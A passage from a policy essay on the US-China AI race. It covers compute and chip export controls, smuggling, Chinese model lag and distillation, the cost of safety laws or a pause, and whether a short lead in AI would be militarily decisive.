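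The United States' lead over China is larger in new chips than in existing ones. Alexander quotes a projection by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, roughly half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old, so the overall American lead should move towards its lead in new chips.

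Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite pictures to check an individual site, a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. They estimated how much heat the buildings could remove from the type, size and number of the cooling units, and therefore how much power the computers inside could use. They used Huawei's sales over time to work out which chips were probably there. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured blurs on the fans suggested that three of the four main buildings were running.

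Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Epoch AI found only two others likely to match it. Yet it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

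### Why China can't make enough chips

Huawei produces far less computing power than Nvidia because it makes fewer AI chips and each is less powerful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In computing power, Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million of its H100 chips and Huawei's about 880,000, less than 4% as much. Even at the extremes of the estimate, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's.

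The immediate obstacle is memory. An AI chip has one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Most leading chips also have stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) around the logic dies, which supply data fast enough to keep the dies from sitting idle. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in late 2024, just before US controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

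Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 chip production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. It expects Huawei to make 750,000 chips with a slower kind of memory, 430,000 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that was stockpiled or smuggled in 2025, 80,000 with newly smuggled HBM, and 240,000 with Chinese HBM. Less than a sixth of the chips would therefore use Chinese HBM, the only HBM that China can count on in future.

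China also has trouble making logic dies. Export controls keep out the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei can use larger dies or put more of them in each chip, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei's best chip of 2026 does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's current B300 does nearly seven times as much as Huawei's chip, and Epoch AI expects the gap to reach 17.5 times in 2027. Chris McGuire got almost the same figure in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 study for the Council on Foreign Relations, by comparing the two companies' published plans.

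Chips also perform worse in practice if the software is poor. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. The figures in H100-equivalents don't include this effect, so they probably overstate Huawei's computing power.

More memory won't be enough to close the gap. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and it gets 2.7 times as much compute out of each gigabyte. Nvidia's total output is therefore nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but its lead in compute per gigabyte to grow to about nine times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. Huawei's output on Chinese HBM would then be just under a million H100-equivalents a year.

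This comparison leaves out other companies on both sides. Huawei's Chinese competitors want the same scarce memory. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

### What could narrow the gap

China would gain computing power fastest if Washington sold it the chips. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which computes about as fast as an H100 and has faster memory. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more compute in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in any single year before 2028 or 2029. That many would also more than double China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk. At the time of that estimate, however, Chinese orders for H200s still had not cleared regulators.

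Selling China newer chips would ease its shortage further. The Institute for Progress estimated in 2025 that a training cluster of B30As, which Nvidia had designed for China, would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. Trump declined to allow B30A sales to China.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it.

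Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help China less than smuggling finished chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei got ten times as much HBM from smugglers in 2028 as from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

Chinese companies also rent foreign chips, which was legal until recently. By ChinaTalk's count, renting is their largest source of compute, and it was growing quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, gives a forecast that rented compute would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That would have been as much as China now has from all sources.

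The US government acted before that could happen. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes a month in which the government and American AI companies acted against chip rental, chip smuggling and distillation.

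If the rule stopped all such rentals, ChinaTalk's estimate would fall by more than a third, to about 1.8 million. It probably won't stop them all, since the government can grant licences and Chinese customers can rent secretly through foreign companies. ChinaTalk also doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centres, though a reader objected that distance is no real barrier. Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, seems to need rented chips. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to them.

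In the longer run, China could make much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese factories use 18 times as many silicon wafers for HBM at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, it would still be about seven times as large as Huawei's.

Huawei also plans to stack one logic die on top of another to get round SMIC's limits, but not in its AI chips until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies were usable, the same defect rate would leave only 12% of full-sized AI dies and about 1% of two-die stacks usable. Huawei may move faster, since *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that it brought forward parts of its plan in September. Even so, chips seem likely to constrain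 China for the rest of the decade if Washington keeps the export controls.

### What a testing law would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that safety laws would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. With a fixed budget and a 2% increase, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large (10 ÷ 1.02).

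If a tenfold compute advantage gives the United States a lead of one to two years, as he assumes, and each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time, a drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten that lead by three to six days. The starting ratio makes little difference. With Epoch AI's ratio of seven to one, the advantage would fall to about 6.9.

Alexander also considers what would happen if the laws added ten times as much to the cost of training as he estimates. With a 10% increase, the United States would have a 9.1-fold advantage and lose two to four weeks. If Congress passed ten such laws, with the increases compounding, training would cost 2.6 times as much, the advantage would fall below fourfold, and the United States would lose five to ten months. He accepts that burdens of that size could change who wins a close race.

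The calculation covers disclosure and testing laws like those in California and New York, outside audits, and chips that report their location. It doesn't cover a licensing law, under which any weeks spent waiting for permission would shorten the lead by the same amount. It also can't be used for pacing or a pause, because neither is an added cost of training.

### What pacing or a pause would cost

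Parrack considers a form of pacing in which companies limit the compute they use for research but keep selling their existing AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers can't run every experiment at once.

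On these figures, the American company could cut its research compute by about 70% and still do research as fast as the Chinese one. If it cut a little over 40% instead, it would have twice the Chinese company's research compute, and Parrack thinks its lead would grow. It could use the freed chips for safety and security work. But as long as Chinese companies can copy American advances, they will gain on a leader that does no more research than they do.

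A pause stops research, so the American lead would shrink however many chips the United States had, but the chips would help afterwards. Suppose a long pause left American companies six months behind. If their research then ran at 1.9 times the Chinese speed, they would close the gap by 0.9 months every month and catch up in just under seven months. This suggests that falling behind wouldn't be permanent, though the estimate is rather optimistic. Parrack's figure of 1.9 assumes equally good models, but a Chinese company that was ahead would have better AI systems helping with its research. The estimate also assumes that American companies kept buying chips during the pause.

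### Why the ratio may overstate the advantage

American companies use many of their chips to serve customers rather than to develop the next model. China could in principle put most of its compute into one project. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If four American companies split the nine units equally and each uses half its share for customers, each has just over one unit left for research, only slightly more than a Chinese project that got all of China's compute.

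Parrack lists this pooling of Chinese compute among the objections to pacing, and it is probably the most serious. But it would be hard to do. More than a third of China's compute is in data centres owned by others, and the rest is a mix of American and Chinese chips of several generations, spread across many sites about the size of Horinger or smaller. Pooling would also require the Chinese companies that serve users to give up their chips.

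There is little sign of such a project so far. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest known clusters of its kind, but TechNode (2026) reports that the chips will be used to answer users' queries and that DeepSeek has no plans to train models on them. Licensed sales could change this. McGuire imagined four Chinese companies each receiving 750,000 H200s in a year. If one company put its whole share in a single data centre, that centre would have about two thirds of the present capacity of Colossus 2.

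Better methods can also make up for missing chips. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described designs from DeepSeek and Moonshot that greatly reduce the compute and memory a model needs. Alexander doubts that Chinese models are more efficient overall, and American companies can adopt any method their competitors publish. Still, a large advantage in chips doesn't guarantee a large advantage in models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, even though the United States owned far more chips.

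Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's rapid construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap. Plentiful power lets Huawei run less efficient chips, and more of them, but it can't replace chips that Huawei is unable to make. China's advantage in electricity would matter much more if American companies couldn't get enough power for the chips they had bought. The 23 million H100-equivalents are Epoch AI's forecast of Nvidia's shipments in 2026, and chips that have been shipped can't be used for research until they have power.

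China may also be trying to win by putting AI to use sooner. In Alexander's account, it accepts that its models will be a year or two behind and concentrates on getting them into factories, drones and robots. If adoption decides the contest, small differences between frontier models matter less, and the United States would give up less by slowing its own down. But using AI across an economy also takes a great many chips. Parrack points out that even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. A large part of that advantage comes from the American chips that serve customers, which don't help in a race to build the best model.

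H100-equivalents are a poor measure of that advantage because they measure arithmetic speed, and answering users often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which are slow at arithmetic but have fast memory. They count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at serving users, according to ChinaTalk. So China is probably less short of compute for running models than for training them.

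### What to measure

The size of the American margin depends most on how companies divide their compute between research and customers. If each leading American and Chinese company told an auditor how it divided its compute, governments could compare the largest research efforts instead of relying on national totals. The American government could require this of American companies but probably not of Chinese ones. For China, the best evidence might be the largest number of chips at a single site, which analysts can estimate from satellite pictures, as they did at Horinger. A site several times larger would be an early sign that China was pooling its chips.

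Washington could find out about rented compute fairly easily. ChinaTalk recommends reviving a rule proposed in January 2024 that would make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, and requiring Nvidia to disclose who uses its chips in foreign-owned data centres in Southeast Asia. Licence applications under the November rule should provide some of the same information. Independent tests of Huawei's chips on real training runs would show how much the on-paper figures overstate their performance. Records of power use would show how many of America's new chips are running.

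Nobody has a good measurement of how much research slows when a company has less compute. Parrack's figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so cutting a company's research compute by three quarters would halve its research speed. If speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the same cut would reduce it by three quarters. An AI company could test this by capping the compute of some research teams for a few months and comparing their results with those of uncapped teams.

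## Whether China would overtake or only follow

Epoch AI estimates that China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. If both countries' stocks double roughly every nine months, China now has about what the United States had two years ago. Yet its best models are only months behind, so Chinese developers must be getting more out of each chip, partly through their own ingenuity and partly by copying American companies. If they mostly copy, an American slowdown would slow them down too, but otherwise they could soon take the lead.

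### How far behind China is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) estimated that the strongest open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind closed models on December 3, 2026. He looked for the first publicly available closed model to score as high as Kimi on a general index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days before December 3. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement.

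The US government estimates a longer lag. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI fits these values to all the results, then compares the best Chinese and American models over time. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American ones that were only two months old.

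CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that were not public, which may explain much of the difference. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen. Still, the gap CAISI measures may be shrinking. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, about as capable as an American model from the previous December.

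In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, based on when American closed models matched the score of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, covers slightly older Chinese models and reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

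The same Chinese model can match the best American models on one test and fall far behind them on another. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the newest American models in a ranking for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had reset the race overnight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

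Almost all these figures compare public models, but American companies also have stronger ones that they haven't released. In April, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. If American companies waited four months between finishing a model and releasing it, and Chinese companies waited one, a measured lag of three months would really be six. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual waiting times. The figures could also overstate the lag, because most of them cover only open-weight models and, according to Anthropic, Chinese developers have begun keeping their best models closed too.

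### How a follower keeps up

A company distilling a rival's model without permission can spread its questions over thousands of fake accounts. In September Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Anthropic is lobbying for action against distillation, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, but OpenAI and Google have documented similar campaigns.

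The number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company come close to a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute. That would make up for much, but not all, of a tenfold shortage of chips. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of output are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

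Distilled copies are worse than the originals, especially when they are much smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on a set of competition mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. A model usually also has to learn by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, and that takes compute and engineering. Competitors also can't distil a model that its developer keeps to itself.

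Chan told the House committee's April hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", that the distillation campaigns were serious but did not fully explain China's progress. He pointed to published Chinese research that American researchers regard as original.

Much of this research makes models cheaper to run. DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention, in which the model processes only the most relevant parts of a long text at each step, and Z.ai adopted the method. Moonshot built a model that stores its parameters as four-bit numbers, which take up much less memory. DeepSeek also invented GRPO, a training method that has a model answer the same question several times and rewards the answers that score above the group's average. This removes the need to train a second model to judge the first.

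Some of China's success may be due to experience. Z.ai grew out of a university group that released its first GLM model in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which analyzes how such a small model could match leading American ones, says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at what it does.

Published papers and open code help the leader as well as the follower. Researchers also move in both directions. Chinese researchers made up up to half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022, according to Chan, but most of those who go to American institutions stay. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for the cost of living.

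Theft could save a follower more time than any of this, since a company that steals a model doesn't have to imitate it. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. How much stolen material has contributed to Chinese models is unknown.

Knowing that something works also helps a follower. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several companies built their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind by Raschka's measure, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that it took about a tenth as much compute to train. In biology, a small academic team had earlier come close to reproducing Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A follower doesn't have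 to repeat the leader's failed experiments, but it still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps making progress in the meantime.

### If the leader slowed down

Some people who favour slowing down infer that China would slow down too, as *America First* did speculatively. The best evidence for this comes from companies that recently lost some of their access to American models. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. According to a source quoted by The Business Times, this was partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that month, using a new design that the company says lets a model match others three or four times its size. So Z.ai lost time on one model but still made progress.

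Others infer that a follower this close would soon overtake the leader. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled his report on Kimi K3 "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, while GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. If American companies had stopped releasing models a few weeks earlier, the best model on the market might have been Chinese.

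Both sides could be partly right. Suppose the leader stops completely with a lead of L months, and the follower moves at a fraction r of its normal speed once there is little left to copy. The follower would catch up after L / r months. A three-month lead would last three months against a follower at full speed and six months against one at half speed. A 12-month lead would last 24 months against a follower at half speed.

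We can roughly estimate r. Parrack estimates that a leading American company can do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. At that rate, a Chinese company working alone would fall nearly six months further behind every year. But Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*. If Parrack is right, copying supplies nearly half of Chinese progress, and r is a little over one half.

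Epoch AI instead attributes the steady lag to the ratio of American to Chinese compute, which hasn't changed much. A stable ratio could keep the lag constant without any copying, but it doesn't explain why the lag is so much shorter than two years. Chinese researchers might also be more efficient than Parrack assumes, in which case r would be higher.

DeepSeek's own researchers estimated internally in October that losing distillation completely would increase their lag, then three to six months, to about nine months, according to The News International. If that increase took a year, they would be moving at between half and three quarters of American speed during that year. But the lag might then stay at nine months, in which case they would return to American speed after a one-time delay. An American halt would also leave them without new American methods to imitate.

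The formula overstates how long a large lead would last, because a follower can keep copying for a while after the leader stops. A company 12 months behind might copy at full speed for nine months, then close the remaining three months of the gap alone at half speed. It would catch up after 15 months instead of 24. If the leader had kept its latest models secret, the follower would have to work alone sooner.

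The follower would take longer to catch up if the leader slowed down than if it halted. Suppose a share a of the follower's progress comes from its own work and the rest rises and falls with the leader's speed. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its normal speed, a lead of L months lasts L / (a(1 − s)) months. With a at one half and the leader at half speed, a three-month lead would last a year, compared with six months if the follower copied nothing.

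Blocking distillation should lengthen the American lead, but it would also leave less reason to expect China to slow down with the United States. A Chinese company that has learned to manage without the outputs of American models loses less when American progress slows. Washington could still gain from blocking distillation, but it shouldn't then use the rate of copying from before the block to predict how China would respond to a pause.

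Epoch AI points out that imitation and distillation mainly help a company catch up, and that only its own innovations can take it past the frontier. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks. That assumes the leader keeps advancing. If it stopped, a Chinese company moving at half speed would still be six months ahead a year after catching up. American companies could then copy it, which would be easy if it published its weights.

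### When AI systems do the research

These calculations assume that research moves at a constant speed, but recursive self-improvement would speed it up. Suppose models with a certain level of ability double the speed of research, and the leader has them six months before the follower. In those six months, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The follower can then make the same progress just as quickly, so the lead is still six months, but the gap in ability between the two sides' models has doubled.

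The lead in months would also grow if the leader had more chips to run its AI researchers on. If progress that takes the leader 12 months takes the follower 24, a six-month lead becomes an 18-month one. Anthropic expects a compute advantage to compound this way, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods and better models for the next round of research. Epoch AI agrees that automated research could widen the gap even if the compute ratio stayed the same. In April it thought the effect so far was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

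The gap between released models doesn't show this effect yet. Although Amodei says the acceleration began in about the summer, Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. These are only two releases by one company, and the American lead may have grown among unreleased models. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models as research tools, so some of the acceleration may be reaching them too.

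If leads do grow, the United States would have more time to spend on safety. China would also have less to copy, because the most important improvements would happen inside American companies before any release. But if the United States stopped at that stage, it would give up the period when its lead was growing fastest.

A close follower might also reach the same stage while the leader waited. If the follower again starts 12 months behind and moves at half the leader's pre-pause speed, but its models double its research speed once it has closed half the gap, it would need 12 months for the first half and six for the second. It would catch up after 18 months instead of 24. It would then keep its new speed even with nobody left to copy, and might accelerate further. The shortage of chips would limit how many automated researchers China could run, but a short lead gives little protection if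 automated research begins during a pause. A lead of a year or two would give the leader more time to notice that China was speeding up and end the pause.

### Finding out how much China copies

Knowing what share of Chinese progress depends on American models would settle much of this disagreement, and the crackdown of November 2026 provides a chance to measure it. If the share is large, the Chinese lag on private tests should grow during 2027, perhaps to the nine months that DeepSeek's researchers expected. But Washington also restricted chip rental in November 2026, which makes the crackdown's effect harder to measure. Analysts could partly separate the two effects by comparing companies that rented a lot of compute abroad with companies that rented little.

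They could also compare skills that users can freely get from American models with skills that safeguards block. American developers block many requests for help with hacking, so the longer lag in cybersecurity fits the idea that Chinese companies copy what they can get. The Decoder suggested distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity. But Moonshot may have put less work into hacking than into coding.

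An experiment would measure more cleanly how much compute developers save by training on an American frontier model's answers. Researchers could train one copy of an open-weight model on those answers and another copy, with the same compute, on data that didn't come from any stronger model, then compare the two on private tests. They would have to repeat this with large models and up-to-date training methods, because savings on a small mathematics model may not carry over to a frontier one.

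Auditors inside American companies could measure the true lead by recording when each unreleased model first reached a given score. Testing whether China could stay in front is harder while it is still behind. Epoch AI credits many of the most notable advances, including modern language models and the first reasoning models, to Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. If a Chinese company made an advance of that size and American companies had to copy it, that would be strong evidence that China could lead as well as follow.

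## Whether a lead would be decisive

If a pause left Chinese developers six months ahead, the loss to the United States would depend on what China could do with that lead. Trump's "whoever wins superintelligence wins" implies that it could be decisive. The idea behind the slogan is a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz quotes a definition in which the holder's technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

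That is a very high bar. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other, but neither can dominate, because both can retaliate. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly get its way in a conflict but might still suffer heavy losses. Only an overwhelming advantage would let it win with negligible losses. A government that expected victory to require the loss of several cities might well choose not to fight.

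### From months to dominance

A lead could become decisive through recursive self-improvement, which can widen the gap in ability even if the lead in months stays the same. The leading country would then put its improved models to work on weapons, hacking and manufacturing, and use the results to dictate terms to its rivals.

Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead would be decisive militarily. His main example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had military technology 20 to 30 years ahead and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. The decisive equipment was fairly ordinary, such as guided munitions and tank sights that worked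 at night and in dust storms.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old speed, a lead of two to three years would be worth 20 to 30 years of earlier progress, which equals the coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War. A six-month lead would be worth only five years, and military technology would have to advance at 50 times the old speed for it to be worth 25. He thinks "mere months" might still be enough if AI improved explosively, because the leader would have superhuman systems while the follower had roughly human-level ones. Hacking alone might then shut down the follower's armed forces.

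In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think the leader's main advantage would be its ability to invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else, rather than any particular weapon. They are defending *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

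Commenters had already argued about the conquistadors in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's book. One pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered an empire of millions, first under Cortés and then under Pizarro. Others replied that European diseases were responsible for much of the Spanish success and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. China and the United States are much less vulnerable in both respects, though a country with better AI might be better at dividing its enemies.

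In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such change.

### No finish line

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that a contest in military AI has no end point. To win a lasting victory, the leader would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor the rival, or threaten it with annihilation until it submitted. Otherwise the rival would eventually gain the same abilities.

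Advocates of racing seldom say which of these they have in mind. Mateusz finds that most stop at the advice to get there first. One exception is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, in which a group of democracies gains military superiority and shares the benefits of AI with countries that join it, until its adversaries prefer the same bargain. But winning over most of the world could take years, and China has recently been only months behind.

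In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander writes that when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had somewhat worse planes, but when it built nuclear weapons, they had nothing comparable. He thinks AI is like the stealth bomber unless it suddenly begins to improve itself at some threshold, in which case reaching that threshold first would matter enormously.

Even its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 didn't give the United States lasting control over the Soviet Union. A commenter in the 2014 discussion thought a ruthless American government could have used its few bombs to dominate the world. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered from far greater losses in 1941 and 1942 and might have overrun the rest of Europe in response. The American government never tried, so this history is reassuring about a Chinese lead only if Beijing would be equally restrained.

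How long a lead lasts depends partly on what it consists of. AI methods spread quickly. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced lithography machines have lasted for decades, because they rest on factories and skills that are hard to write down. They treat AI as different, but America's advantage in compute depends on those same lithography machines, so it may last much longer than an advantage in methods.

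A head start in economic growth is also less decisive if the follower later gets the same technology. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could raise growth to tens of percent a year. Suppose the Chinese and American economies were the same size and each grew at 3% a year until AI raised that to 30%. If China got the technology one year before the United States, its economy would end up 26% larger (1.30 ÷ 1.03). With a five-year head start, it would end up 3.2 times as large.

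New abilities also take time to put to use. Michael Mazarr, a defence analyst at RAND, expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). Many advantages would take years to become tangible, because scientists have to validate discoveries and factories have to make things. This argument is good for drones and missile interceptors but weaker for hacking, which needs no factory. A short lead would probably matter most in cyberattacks, until the other side found and fixed the flaws that the leader was exploiting.

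### Nuclear weapons and occupations

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sabotage missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could threaten a rival's ability to retaliate.

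The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. An attacker can't test such a complex operation under real conditions. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon concludes that even a country with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney thinks an attack on an arsenal could leave dozens of usable warheads.

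One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows how hard missile defence is. He notes that Israel and its allies stopped "99%" of about 300 missiles Iran launched. The remaining three or so could each destroy a city if they carried nuclear warheads. A much better defence might be possible after years of explosive industrial growth, but a rival would probably notice it being developed and have time to respond.

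Much stronger countries have also failed to subdue weaker ones that had no nuclear weapons. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq supports both sides of this argument, since the United States could destroy its army in days in 1991 but struggled to control the country after 2003. Mateusz also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently repelled outsiders. This example is weaker because outsiders have little to gain there and have mostly chosen to leave the islanders alone.

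These failures wouldn't reassure Americans who feared that China could destroy their armed forces, even if it couldn't govern the United States afterwards. Aschenbrenner expects robotic police to make dictators more secure at home, and such police might make occupations easier too.

A lead of a few months therefore seems decisive only if AI speeds up military research enormously and the results can disable a nuclear power before it reacts. The first condition is easier to imagine than it was when Alexander wrote his essay in the GPT-4 era, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, but there is much less evidence for the second.

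### Why a decisive lead makes racing dangerous

If a lead isn't decisive, the United States could lose it for a while and then recover, so a short delay would do some harm, but not much. Arbel and Tokson think an American lead is worth having, and Mazarr wants the United States to avoid falling far behind.

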